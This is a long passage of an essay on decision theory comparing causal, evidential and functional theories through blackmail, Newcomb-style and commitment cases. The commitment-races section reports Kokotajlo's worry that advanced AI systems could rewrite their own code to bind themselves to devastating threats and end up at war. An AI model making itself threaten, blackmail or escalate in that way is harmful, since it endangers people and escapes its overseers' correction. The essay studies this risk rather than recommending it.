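Pride can also deter blackmailers. Schwarz describes a man so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and his blackmailer than pay. CDT recommends that he refuse, and a blackmailer who knows about his pride will leave him alone. He doesn't need resolute choice, because he would prefer to refuse if he were blackmailed. The trading system would have to value its pride at more than $50 million to be protected in this way.

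### Letters about termites

A blackmailer can also make money without threatening anyone. Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe such a case, XOR blackmail, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he wrote to her. He writes only if she has termites or will pay, but not both, which is what "XOR" means in logic. In the letter, he explains this rule and asks for the money.

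Suppose the homeowner follows EDT and receives the letter. If she pays, she must be free of termites, so she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, she must have termites, so she loses $1,000,000. Paying is much better news, so she pays.

Paying does not remove termites, and people who would pay have them as often as people who would refuse. The only difference is that people who would pay receive the letter when their houses are sound, and people who would refuse receive it when their houses are infested. If the chance of termites is p, someone who would refuse loses an average of $1,000,000 × p. Someone who would pay loses another $1,000 × (1 − p) on average, because she pays the predictor whenever she has no termites. Levinstein and Soares count the $1,000 as lost even when no letter arrives, which overstates the cost of being willing to pay but doesn't affect their conclusion.

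A follower of CDT refuses without needing any resolve, because paying would not affect whether she has termites.

In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, a trading system believes there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal follows the same rule in deciding whether to ask for $100 million. If the system would refuse, it loses an average of $0.6 million. If it would pay, it loses an average of $100.2 million, because it also hands over $100 million in the 99.6 per cent of cases where there is no scandal.

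Philosophers have suggested ways for followers of EDT to avoid treating their own acts as misleading evidence. According to the "tickle defence", an agent who knows her own desires already has the evidence that her act would give her. In the smoking case, someone who knows how much she wants to smoke learns nothing more about her lesion by smoking. Another proposal, ratification, requires an agent to choose only an act that would still look best once she was sure she would choose it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that neither proposal works against XOR blackmail. The letter connects termites to what she does, whatever she desires, so she pays even if she knows herself perfectly. She also pays if she is already confident that she will pay.

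The essay *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* introduces a variant called OR blackmail. The homeowner now thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she has termites, which would cost her $100,000. A highly accurate predictor emails her to ask for $1,000. He explains that he checked whether she has termites and whether she would pay in response to this email, and that he wrote only because at least one of these is true.

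If she refuses, she almost certainly has termites, so she expects to lose about $100,000. If she pays, her paying is enough to explain why he wrote, so the email is no evidence of termites and their probability stays at 50 per cent. She then expects to lose $50,000 from termites plus the $1,000 payment, or $51,000. A follower of EDT therefore pays, and by the same reasoning would pay any sum below $50,000.

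The policies compare differently. The table assumes that the predictor never errs.

| | She has termites | She has no termites | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay | Email arrives, loses $101,000 | Email arrives, loses $1,000 | $51,000 |
| She would refuse | Email arrives, loses $100,000 | No email, loses nothing | $50,000 |

Being willing to pay costs her $1,000 whether or not she has termites. The $100,000 in her reasoning is what people who refuse and have termites lose. People who refuse and have no termites lose nothing, but they never receive the email, so she leaves them out of the comparison.

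The essay also gives a more extreme example, in which a predictor tells an altruistic person that either a certain atrocity in the distant past killed a million people or she is going to blow herself up. She initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the atrocity happened, and she would gladly die to make a million deaths that much less likely. If she follows EDT, she kills herself, although this cannot save anyone who died in the past.

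### Why the plan must come before the letter

A resolute follower of EDT can avoid paying by making a plan before she hears from the predictor. At that point, neither plan is evidence about termites, so the probability that she has them is 50 per cent either way. She expects to lose $50,000 if she plans to refuse and $51,000 if she plans to pay, so she plans to refuse. If the email arrives, she concludes that she almost certainly has termites. Paying would now be better news by about $49,000, but she sticks to her plan and refuses.

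She could not adopt this plan after reading the email. EDT evaluates plans as it does acts, by how good the news of choosing them would be given everything she knows. Once she knows that the predictor has written, planning to refuse is evidence of termites, just as refusing is. She would therefore plan to pay, and being resolute would only make her keep to that plan.

It is harder to say whether her earlier plan still binds her under Gauthier's test. Once she has the email, she expects to lose about $100,000 by refusing, which is worse than the $51,000 she would have expected to lose without a commitment. But her plan did not cause the termites, and without it they would have cost her $101,000. The same problem arose for the farmer who broke his leg on the way to give an assurance. If the comparison leaves out bad luck that the commitment did not cause, she is $1,000 better off with the plan,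 and it binds her.

Followers of EDT and CDT have different deadlines for making such plans. A follower of EDT can resolve to refuse even after the predictor has written, as long as she does not yet know that he has, because her resolution is still evidence that he predicted a refusal. A follower of CDT facing ordinary blackmail must make her plan before the blackmailer predicts her choice, because making it has to help cause him to leave her alone.

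That may be impossible, as Soares and Fallenstein show with a case they call Retro Blackmail. The researcher with the virus now bases his prediction on the system's original source code. The system gets a chance to modify itself to refuse, but only after he has the code. He knows this, so he works out whether a system with that code would make the change.

If the system follows CDT, it leaves itself unmodified because its choice has no effect on what the researcher concludes from the old code. If he concludes that it will refuse, it is safe anyway, and if he concludes that it will pay, it is better off being able to pay. It might even spend $49 million to avoid the modification. The researcher can follow this reasoning too, so he releases the virus. An earlier opportunity to modify itself would not help the system, because the original code existed before it made any decisions. A system that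 follows EDT could still resolve to refuse before learning that the virus was out, because resolving to refuse would be evidence that the researcher had predicted that it would.

Soares and Fallenstein see a more promising approach in updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under its first idea, policy selection, an agent works out which policy, meaning a response to each possible observation, would have been best, and then follows it. Theorists call such an agent updateless because it chooses its policy without first updating on its observations. It can refuse ordinary blackmail even if it first considers the problem after the threat arrives. If it evaluates policies by their causal effects, however, it still pays in Retro Blackmail. Dai's theory therefore also has the agent treat its choice as settling the output of every copy of its decision procedure, as FDT does.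 Soares and Fallenstein credit this second idea to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

Soares and Fallenstein also cite Gauthier's 1994 paper as an earlier defence of choosing whole policies. But the test Gauthier defends in that paper would let the system pay whenever the blackmailer had wrongly expected payment. His older standard, under which an agent should follow a plan if it was the best one to adopt, is closer to policy selection.

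Mistakes by the predictor matter much less in the termite cases than in ordinary blackmail. Suppose the OR blackmailer always knows whether there are termites but correctly predicts the homeowner's response only 99 per cent of the time. A homeowner who would refuse now sometimes gets an email when her house is sound, but she ignores it and loses nothing. Refusing therefore remains the better policy however bad his predictions are. In ordinary blackmail, an error can cost the victim $150 million, because refusing brings about the harm.

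A follower of EDT also keeps paying when the predictor becomes unreliable. If he is right 99 per cent of the time, she expects to lose about $99,000 by refusing and $51,300 by paying. She stops paying only if his accuracy falls below about 51 per cent, which is barely better than guessing.

### Resolute blackmailers

A blackmailer can be resolute too. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) observes that threats are usually hard to believe because carrying them out would hurt the blackmailer or be irrational. The blackmailer therefore has to make his threat plausible enough for the victim to act on it, and being known as resolute already makes it so.

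In *The Blackmail Equation*, a blog post that presents a model by Yudkowsky, a blackmailer commits to revealing a countess's affair with a baron unless she pays. If his commitment is credible, she will generally pay, and he never has to reveal anything. This can work even if the blackmailer is the baron himself, even though the revelation would ruin him too.

If the baron accepts Gauthier's test, he cannot sincerely make this threat, just as the farmer on the lane could not make his, so the countess can safely refuse. The researcher's virus, however, is a precommitment. Once he has released it, it will activate unless he receives the money. He has no further decision to make, so his victim is no safer if he rejects carrying out failed threats.

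A blackmailer can also resolve to threaten everyone, including people he expects to refuse. The victim's resolve protected her only because he first checked whether she would pay. The next table uses the figures from the virus case to show what happens when each side has a fixed policy and the blackmailer predicts perfectly.

| | Victim would pay | Victim would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer threatens only people who will pay | Victim loses $100M, blackmailer gains $100M | No threat, and nobody loses anything |
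| Blackmailer threatens everyone | Victim loses $100M, blackmailer gains $100M | Both lose $150M |

The victim's best plan is to pay if she knows that this blackmailer threatens everyone, but the blackmailer's best plan is to leave her alone if he knows that she will refuse whatever he does. Each wants the other to adapt, and if neither does, both get their worst outcome. Decision theory for a single agent cannot determine the victim's best plan here, because that depends on whether her resolve influenced the blackmailer's or his influenced hers.

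One contributor to the online discussion *the game theory of blackmail* argues that the blackmailer doesn't always commit first, even though he makes the threat before the victim responds. If both sides choose complete policies in advance, they are in effect choosing simultaneously. Another contributor objects that real blackmail takes place over several turns. This objection applies to people who decide as they go along, but not to a resolute chooser, who has already decided how she will respond.

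### Commitment races

If each side benefits when the other adapts, both have a reason to commit early. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger. It concerns agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and is unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless doing so would harm their reputations too much.

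Among agents like these, whoever commits first has a large advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

According to Kokotajlo, an agent gives way to the commitments it knows about when it chooses. An agent that can predict others in detail may therefore give way to a commitment that nobody has made yet, so being first does not necessarily mean acting earlier in time. Agents are under pressure to commit before learning much about anyone else. Becoming updateless is an extreme example, since it amounts to making a great many commitments at once. Agents would do better as a group if they all learned more first, but each gains by committing before the others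 do.

Kokotajlo worries mainly about advanced AI systems. He imagines two that both resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but use different formulas for dividing gains fairly. Each regards a demand for more than its own formula allows as bullying. When they meet years later, demands that seem reasonable to one seem like bullying to the other, and their commitments require them to go to war.

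The example shows that a resolve to resist blackmail can cause conflict, because the agent has to decide what counts as blackmail. One possible test is whether someone would still carry out the act if he were sure it would not change the other side's behaviour. By this test, a customer who will switch to a cheaper supplier unless the price falls is only giving a warning. But suppose two people can share $10 only if one accepts the division the other proposes. Someone who announces that she will reject anything less than half is making a threat by this test, although many people would call her demand fair.

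Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee the disaster and choose better commitments, because the pressure to commit early may make them choose while they still know too little. He also responds to the objection that people rarely carry out devastating threats. He says that an AI system could make itself carry one out by changing its own code, that other agents could verify this more easily than they could with a person, and that some AI systems may have little to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He does not claim that disaster is the likely outcome, and he is unsure how serious the problem is. The argument is strongest for agents that can inspect or predict one another well. People are less able to escalate such a race because they find it hard to bind themselves or to prove that they have done so.

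None of the proposed remedies is clearly adequate. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about superintelligent AI, suggested that an agent should avoid simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment, so that the other side's commitments cannot influence it. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the proposed solution could stop a small conflict between two sets of commitments from turning into a disaster.

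Another remedy is a compulsory waiting period. No commitment binds anyone until the period ends, when each party confirms or withdraws its commitment, depending on what the others decide. This gives the parties a chance to discover incompatible commitments, but they may start a new race over the final decision. They also need to agree on the procedure beforehand.

Agents can also refuse only some of the time. Suppose someone demands $6 of the $10, and the other person thinks an equal split is fair. If she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, he expects slightly less than $5, so he gains nothing by asking for more than half. If he sincerely believes that $6 is fair, they still reach an agreement about five times in six. Similarly, the trading system could refuse slightly more than 40 per cent of the time. A researcher who gains $100 million if it pays and loses $150 million if it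 refuses would then lose money on average by releasing the virus. When two sides sincerely disagree about what is fair, this approach prevents fewer agreements than always refusing would, but it prevents more as their views move apart. Someone who sincerely demands $9 of the $10 would get an agreement only about 55 per cent of the time.

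## Resolute plans as a defence of causal and evidential decision theory

In several well-known objections to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent who follows the theory gives up money to avoid a choice she foresees having to make later, even though nobody is blackmailing her. Critics conclude that CDT is false. A defender can reply that the theory is sound and that the agent only needs to make a plan and keep to it. How well this reply works depends largely on when the predictor in these cases makes his prediction.

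### The Frustrater

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells (2019) describe a case they call the Frustrater. An agent may take box A, box B, or an envelope that holds $40. The boxes are opaque and hold $100 between them. Yesterday a reliable predictor, who likes to frustrate people, predicted what she would take and divided the $100 accordingly.

| | He predicted A | He predicted B | He predicted the envelope |
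|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope. They also defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so their objection is not the usual one made by one-boxers. A follower of EDT would take the envelope too, because if she takes a box, it is probably empty.

CDT never recommends the envelope. Let a, b and e be the agent's probabilities that he predicted A, B and the envelope. She cannot affect his prediction, so CDT uses the same three probabilities to evaluate each option:

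value of A = 100b + 50e

value of B = 100a + 50e

Since a, b and e add up to 1, the values of the two boxes add up to $100. Whatever she believes, at least one box is therefore worth $50 or more to her, and the envelope is worth only $40. So she takes a box, although she knows that people who take a box nearly always find it empty.

### Two Rooms

Some defenders of CDT are not troubled by this. Spencer (2021), in *An argument against causal decision theory*, tries to persuade them without relying on intuitions about the envelope. His case, Two Rooms, adds an earlier choice. The agent can enter Room 1 and get $35, or enter Room 2 and face the Frustrater, who predicted yesterday what she would take if she went in.

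Under CDT, she ignores the evidence an act provides only when she evaluates acts available to her now. At the door, she is not yet choosing between the boxes, so she treats her later choice like any other future event. She expects to take a box and find it empty. If the predictor is almost perfect, Room 2 is worth almost nothing to her.

Spencer also gives figures for a weaker predictor. Suppose she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that A holds the $100, a 40 per cent chance that B does, and a 20 per cent chance that they hold $50 each. If one box holds all the money, she has a 20 per cent chance of picking it. Room 2 is then worth

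0.4 × $20 + 0.4 × $20 + 0.2 × $50 = $26.

In both cases she takes the $35, though she could have walked into Room 2 and taken $40.

This violates what Spencer calls the Guaranteed Principle. A decision *guarantees* a sum if the agent knows that some particular option in it would give her that sum, and it *forces* a sum if she knows that every option would. Under the principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees a sum to one that forces a smaller sum. Spencer derives it from the idea that a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options. For example, she would rather be forced to take $40 than $35, and adding options to the $40 cannot make her situation worse.

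The principle applies only to agents who are perfectly rational and know it. Someone with a brain lesion that made her choose the worst option available would be wise to avoid tempting choices. Spencer thinks a follower of CDT is in a similar position. She is right to stay out of Room 2 given that she would take a box there, and her mistake is being someone who would take one.

### Paying to avoid an offer

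A follower of CDT can even pay to avoid an offer she is free to refuse. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) starts with a single choice, the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has already predicted her choice, with 75 per cent accuracy, and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy.

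Whichever box she buys, there is a 25 per cent chance that it holds $3, so on average she loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. But a follower of CDT buys one. Every possible prediction leaves at least one box full, so the probabilities she assigns to the two boxes being full add up to at least 1. She must therefore give at least one box a probability of 1/2 or more, which makes it worth at least $1.50 to her, and it costs only $1. Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that her box is worth only 75 cents.

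In the extended version, the seller makes his prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he tells the buyer that he will withdraw the offer if she pays him $0.20. She knows that she will buy a box on Tuesday if he offers one, and on Monday she expects that to cost her $0.25. She therefore pays, and loses $0.20 for certain, although she would have lost nothing if she had turned down both offers.

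Oesterheld and Conitzer trace the loss to Tuesday's choice. Someone who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if she knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday. They accept that a person's perspective can reasonably change over time. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT would pay before the prediction to be made to take one box, but would want both boxes after it, because she could no longer influence the prediction. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday here, because the buyer has no influence over the contents of the boxes on either day.

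A defender of CDT may doubt that anyone could predict the buyer so well. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any accuracy better than chance is enough if the seller adjusts the prize. If he predicts her choice correctly 55 per cent of the time, he can put between $2 and about $2.22 in the other box, and she will still buy and still lose on average. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost against human opponents. Tossing a coin would protect the buyer, but CDT never gives her a positive reason to toss one, and the seller could empty the boxes if he saw her do it.

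They also consider a remedy close to resolute choice, which they call policy-CDT. On Tuesday, the buyer follows the policy she would have committed to on Monday if she could have. Her possible policies are to pay the $0.20, to buy the first box, to buy the second, or to refuse everything. Refusing everything is better than paying, whatever the boxes contain, so she does not pay, and nobody can inflict a sure loss on her.

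But she would not choose a policy of refusing everything. The seller has already filled the boxes by Monday, and according to CDT one of them is still worth at least $0.50 more than its price. Under policy-CDT she therefore declines Monday's offer and buys a box on Tuesday. She loses $0.25 on average by doing so, which is more than the certain loss of $0.20 she avoids.

The remedy also depends on one person making both decisions. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that the buyer's spouse, who shares her beliefs, decision theory and bank account, decides on Monday whether to pay. If both follow ordinary CDT, the spouse pays. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unclear what policy-CDT should imply for this couple, because the buyer's policy does not cover her spouse's decision, and the spouse cannot choose the buyer's policy. They also object that the theory's verdict could depend on whether some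 trivial earlier decision had given the buyer an occasion to plan.

### Plans made before and after the prediction

Two Rooms shows more clearly why timing matters. In Spencer's version, the predictor acted yesterday, before the agent considered any plan. If she compares whole plans at the door by their causal results, she values Room 1 at $35, Room 2 with the envelope at $40, and Room 2 with one of the boxes at $50 or more. She therefore adopts a plan to take a box, carries it out, and almost certainly gets nothing, whereas a sophisticated follower of CDT gets $35.

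*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, the essay that introduced OR blackmail, changes the timing so that the predictor makes his prediction only after she has entered Room 2. A plan she adopts at the door can therefore influence how he fills the boxes. She plans to take the envelope, because that plan would bring her $40, while planning to take a box would bring her almost nothing.

| | Prediction made yesterday | Prediction made after she enters Room 2 |
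|---|---|---|
| Myopic follower of CDT | Room 2, a box, about $0 | Room 2, a box, about $0 |
| Sophisticated follower of CDT | Room 1, $35 | Room 1, $35 |
| Resolute follower of CDT | Room 2, a box, about $0 | Room 2, the envelope, $40 |
| Follower of EDT | Room 2, the envelope, $40 | Room 2, the envelope, $40 |

The later prediction only has to be right more than about 47 per cent of the time for the envelope to be the best plan, if the predictor spreads his errors evenly over the other two options.

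Carrying out this plan takes resolve. In front of the boxes, the agent believes that the predictor expected her to take the envelope, so each box probably holds $50. She takes the $40 anyway. Her commitment passes Gauthier's test, because without it she would have taken the $35 in Room 1. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer could protect herself in the same way by planning before Sunday to refuse everything. On Tuesday she would think it 87.5 per cent likely that any given box held $3 (if the seller's mistakes were evenly divided between the boxes), and she would be turning down an expected profit of more than $1.60. She would also have kept the $0.20 she would otherwise have paid on Monday.

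Resoluteness can therefore protect a follower of CDT in Two Rooms and the Adversarial Offer, but only if she plans before the prediction. If she plans later, she can still claim to satisfy Spencer's version of the Guaranteed Principle, since she prefers Room 2, but satisfying it means little if she enters Room 2 and takes an empty box.

### Whether a plan is an option

Spencer anticipates the appeal to plans. He agrees that if "enter Room 2 and take box A" were an option at the door, a follower of CDT would prefer Room 2 and the conflict with his principle would disappear. But he denies that such options exist, because at the door she can settle which room to enter but not what she will take once she is in Room 2. He cites Hedden in support and names McClennen as a defender of the opposite view.

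A resolute chooser can reply that even entering a room takes several steps, and that a person who decides to enter decides on all of them at once. If she reliably does what she has planned, it is hard to see why she could decide what to do for the next few seconds but not for the next minute. Spencer can answer that, whatever she decided at the door, she will be able to choose again in front of the boxes. This is again the dispute about separability, which Two Rooms does not settle.

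What counts as an option also matters in *Frustration and Delay*. One of two boxes holds $1 million and the other is empty. The agent can take a box now, or accept $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. A brain scan has already predicted which box she will eventually take, and the $1 million is in the other one. Accepting the $1,000 doesn't affect which box she chooses or what the boxes contain.

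A follower of CDT turns the $1,000 down. Her values for taking A now and taking B now add up to $1 million, so one of them is worth at least $500,000 to her. If she waits, she will choose a box later, and she expects to choose the empty one. With a scan that is right 99 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000.

If plans are options, she can accept the $1,000 and plan to take the box she would otherwise have taken now. This is $1,000 better than taking it now, wherever the million is, and following the plan later requires no sacrifice, because nothing she learns from accepting the $1,000 changes which box she prefers. She will probably still miss the million, but she keeps the $1,000. *Frustration and Delay* rejects this defence, arguing that binding her future self is not one of her options. A defender might answer that she does not need to bind her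 future self, who will agree with her.

In a comment on Schwarz's post *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (2021), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives a case in which the later self does not agree. An agent chooses one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has already predicted which box she will end up with and left it empty. He put $100 in the next box and a bill requiring her to pay $100 in the remaining one.

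Suppose she has chosen A. She will end up with A or B, and whichever of these he predicted, B is worth $100 more than A. So a follower of CDT pays $60 to swap A for B, and finds B empty. She could have chosen B at the start for free. A resolute chooser rules out paying to swap and keeps her first box, although by then she would rather swap. That box is also empty, but she has saved $60. In this case, and in *Frustration and Delay*, planning helps even though the prediction came first, because the agent can avoid a needless cost without outguessing the predictor.

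### Ahmed's Insurance

Spencer thinks that some foreseeable losses of this kind are not signs of irrationality. His example, Ahmed's Insurance, is adapted from one by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. A transparent box holds $10. An opaque box holds $50 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and a debt of $50 if he expected her to take both. After choosing, but before looking inside the opaque box, she must make one of two bets. She can bet that he predicted correctly, staking $75 to win $25, or that he did not, staking $25 to win $75.

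Suppose he is right 90 per cent of the time, and she starts out thinking the two predictions are equally likely. When she places the bet, she already knows which boxes she took, and this is evidence of what he predicted.

| Plan | If he predicted one box | If he predicted both | Value before she chooses a box | Value when she bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box, bet that he was right | $75 | −$125 | −$25 | $55 |
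| Take the opaque box, bet that he was wrong | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet that he was right | −$15 | −$15 | −$15 | −$15 |
| Take both, bet that he was wrong | $135 | −$65 | $35 | −$45 |

She will bet that he was right, whichever boxes she has taken. She foresees this, so at the start she compares −$25 for the opaque box with −$15 for both. She takes both, for a sure loss of $15, although she could have made $25 for certain.

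Spencer compares the agent's earlier and later selves to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. By the earlier self's figures, taking both boxes is better whichever bet follows, and by the later self's, betting that the predictor was right is better whichever boxes she took. Spencer thinks both choices are rational and expects many supporters of CDT to agree.

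Spencer finds no such excuse in Two Rooms. If the agent thinks A and B are equally likely to hold the $100, both of her selves value Room 1 at $35, Room 2 with a box at $50 and Room 2 with the envelope at $40. Both therefore prefer every plan involving Room 2 to Room 1, yet she chooses Room 1. So Spencer bases his argument on the Guaranteed Principle rather than on the fact that someone can exploit her.

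McClennen's account of cooperating selves seems to fit Ahmed's Insurance. Both selves prefer a sure gain of $25 to a sure loss of $15, so they have reason to cooperate on taking the opaque box and betting that the predictor was wrong. But the plan the earlier self values most at the outset, at $35, is to take both boxes and bet that the predictor was wrong. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, people who carry out that plan lose $45 on average, three times the $15 loss that resoluteness was supposed to prevent.

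Under Gauthier's test, she could abandon the bad plan, because once she has taken both boxes, keeping to it is worth −$45 to her, and without a commitment she would have lost only $15. The cooperative plan passes the test. In this case, the arguments for resolute choice support a better plan than does the rule alone of adopting whatever looks best at the start.

Schwarz explains that the rule goes wrong because, in cases like this, a plan can have the highest causal value only while the agent expects not to choose it. The plan to take both boxes and bet against the predictor looks attractive as long as he may well have expected her to take one box. As she becomes sure that she will carry out the plan, she also becomes sure that he foresaw her taking both. Schwarz therefore considers a version of CDT that allows her to choose a plan only if it would still look best once she had settled on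 it.

Even then, being able to choose whole plans can leave her worse off. In Schwarz's variant, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take only that box. She may also toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor always foresees her choice but not how the coin will land. Afterwards she makes the same kind of bet as before.

If she makes the two decisions separately, she can take the opaque box and then bet that he was right, which brings her $125. She cannot settle on this as a single plan, because if the box is full, taking both boxes and betting that he was wrong would bring her $175. The only plan that still looks best once she has settled on it is to toss the coin and bet that he was wrong. It brings her $75 on average, because the box then has only an even chance of being full. Schwarz concludes that she should not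 bind her later choices even if she could. The case is artificial, but it shows that a follower of CDT cannot assume that control over her later choices will help her.

### Changing the theory instead

Some defenders of CDT would rather revise the theory than rely on resolve. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that people who favour the envelope are averse to risk. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which an agent values an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of her chance of doing at least that well. In Solomon's example, the function squares the probability, so a 50 per cent chance counts as 25 per cent.

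Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the Frustrater predicted the envelope, and a 25 per cent chance for each box. If she takes a box, she has a 75 per cent chance of at least $50 and a 25 per cent chance of $100. She values the box at

$50 × 0.75² + $50 × 0.25² = $31.25,

so she prefers the envelope. If she knows that she will take it, she also prefers Room 2 to the $35, and she needs no resolve at any point.

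But her preference for the envelope is unstable. The more confident she is that she will take it, the more likely it is that each box holds $50, and if she is confident enough, she prefers a box. Solomon lets her keep deliberating until her opinions settle. With a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, she ends up indifferent between all three options and about 85 per cent confident that she will take the envelope. He thinks this is close enough to the intuition, since taking the envelope is then permissible and likely.

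Solomon's answer may not be enough for Two Rooms. If she thinks at the door that she is only 85 per cent likely to take the envelope, she has about a 13 per cent chance of leaving Room 2 with nothing. By her own way of weighing risks, Room 2 is then worth about $30, so she takes the $35. The answer works better if she can be sure of choosing the envelope, but Solomon's theory of deliberation does not allow her to be sure.

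Solomon shows that this kind of risk aversion also leads to the Allais preferences. An agent who adopts it to escape Two Rooms will therefore face the Allais tree, where her plan can conflict with her later preference, and she will again have to decide whether to be resolute.

Solomon recognises that many supporters of CDT think risk aversion about value itself is irrational. He refers them to a plan-based version of CDT that Gerard Rothfus proposed in 2022. Rothfus evaluates future acts in the same way as present ones, which removes the mismatch that causes the trouble at the door. His version respects the Guaranteed Principle in Spencer's problem, but he shows that treating present and future acts alike does not always ensure this. Solomon also suggests that inconsistency over time may not be such a serious fault.

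Oesterheld and Conitzer also mention the possibility of giving the buyer a range of probabilities for the contents of each box instead of a single figure. If she judges each purchase by the least favourable probabilities in the range, she buys nothing. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Many people want a theory that recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer argue that this is harder than it looks, using a case that combines the two problems. The envelope holds $40, and the boxes hold $200 between them, divided to thwart the choice a predictor expected the agent to make. She can also pay $20 for the envelope, and if a second predictor expected her to pay, he added $40 to the envelope and $40 to each box.

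Borchert and Spencer think that someone who accepts both intuitions should take the envelope without paying, since paying $20 for it is like leaving $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem. EDT recommends paying, because people who pay end up with $60, and CDT recommends a box. No weighted average of the two theories' values favours the free envelope, and neither do two theories that Gallow and Spencer designed partly to satisfy both intuitions.

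Resolute planning does not help a follower of CDT here either, because taking the free envelope is never her best plan. If she plans before the predictions, she will pay the $20, because that plan brings $60 and taking the envelope for free brings $40. If she plans afterwards, she will choose a box.

### Paying not to know

The Frustrater is not a problem for a follower of EDT, but she can lose money by avoiding information. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* returns to the original Newcomb's problem, where the second box is closed and the predictor is almost never wrong. If she is told nothing about the prediction, she takes only the closed box and expects $1 million. Now someone threatens to tell her the prediction.

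Once she knows the prediction, she will take both boxes, as she does in the transparent version. The predictor will have foreseen this and left the closed box empty, so she will get $1,000. She would therefore pay up to $998,999 not to hear the prediction. If the predictor is right only 99 per cent of the time, she would pay at most about $979,000, the difference between $990,000 and $11,000. She could keep that money by hearing the prediction and taking one box anyway. A follower of CDT would pay nothing, since she takes both boxes whatever she hears.

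A resolute follower of EDT makes her plan before she hears the prediction. Planning to take only the closed box, whatever she hears, is strong evidence that the box is full, so she adopts that plan and refuses to pay. She then nearly always hears that the box is full, and she leaves the extra $1,000 behind. As in the blackmail cases, she can still make this plan after the predictor has acted.

A predictor who is 99 per cent accurate will sometimes be wrong about her, and she will then hear that the closed box is empty. Her plan requires her to take only that box and leave $1,000 behind. Gauthier's test would release her from the plan, because she would have expected $11,000 without a commitment. But if she takes both boxes whenever she hears that the closed one is empty, the predictor will be right whichever prediction he makes. If he predicts one box, she will hear that the closed box is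 full and take only that box, and if he predicts two, she will hear that it is empty and take both. His accuracy then gives her no assurance that the million will be there.

This difficulty does not arise in the transparent version, where the predictor considers only what she would do if she saw both boxes full. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that before she looks, an ordinary follower of EDT would pay for a device that made her take one box. A resolute follower can avoid paying for the device, but she has to leave the $1,000 behind while looking at the million.

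## From resolute plans to resolute one-boxing

A resolute agent who can see $1,000 and leaves it behind knows that she is making herself poorer. Critics of functional decision theory (FDT) treat such choices as a strong reason to reject it. But if followers of CDT and EDT may rely on resolute plans to avoid their own losses, they will sometimes have to make such choices too, which makes it hard for them to object to FDT on this ground.

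### The Bomb case

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, presses the objection with a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a live bomb, and if she takes it, she will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to predict which box she would take. He put a bomb in Left if he predicted Right and left it empty otherwise. He errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. He left a note explaining that he predicted Right and so planted the bomb. The agent is happy. She is also the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again, so she has no reputation to protect.

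FDT recommends Left. If the agent's decision procedure output Left, the predictor's simulation would have output Left too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100. CDT and EDT recommend Right because she can see the bomb.

FDT's reasoning is easier to follow if we compare policies. An agent who would take Right on seeing a bomb pays $100 almost every time, while an agent who would take Left even then pays nothing but dies in one case in a trillion trillion. The second policy is better on average unless the agent values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

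This comparison assumes that the predictor considered what she would do if she saw a bomb. MacAskill does not specify this, but *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post about FDT, adds it to the story.

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the highest payoff. Some people hold that nobody should be completely certain of any fact about the world. MacAskill answers that a principle about near certainty would work just as well.

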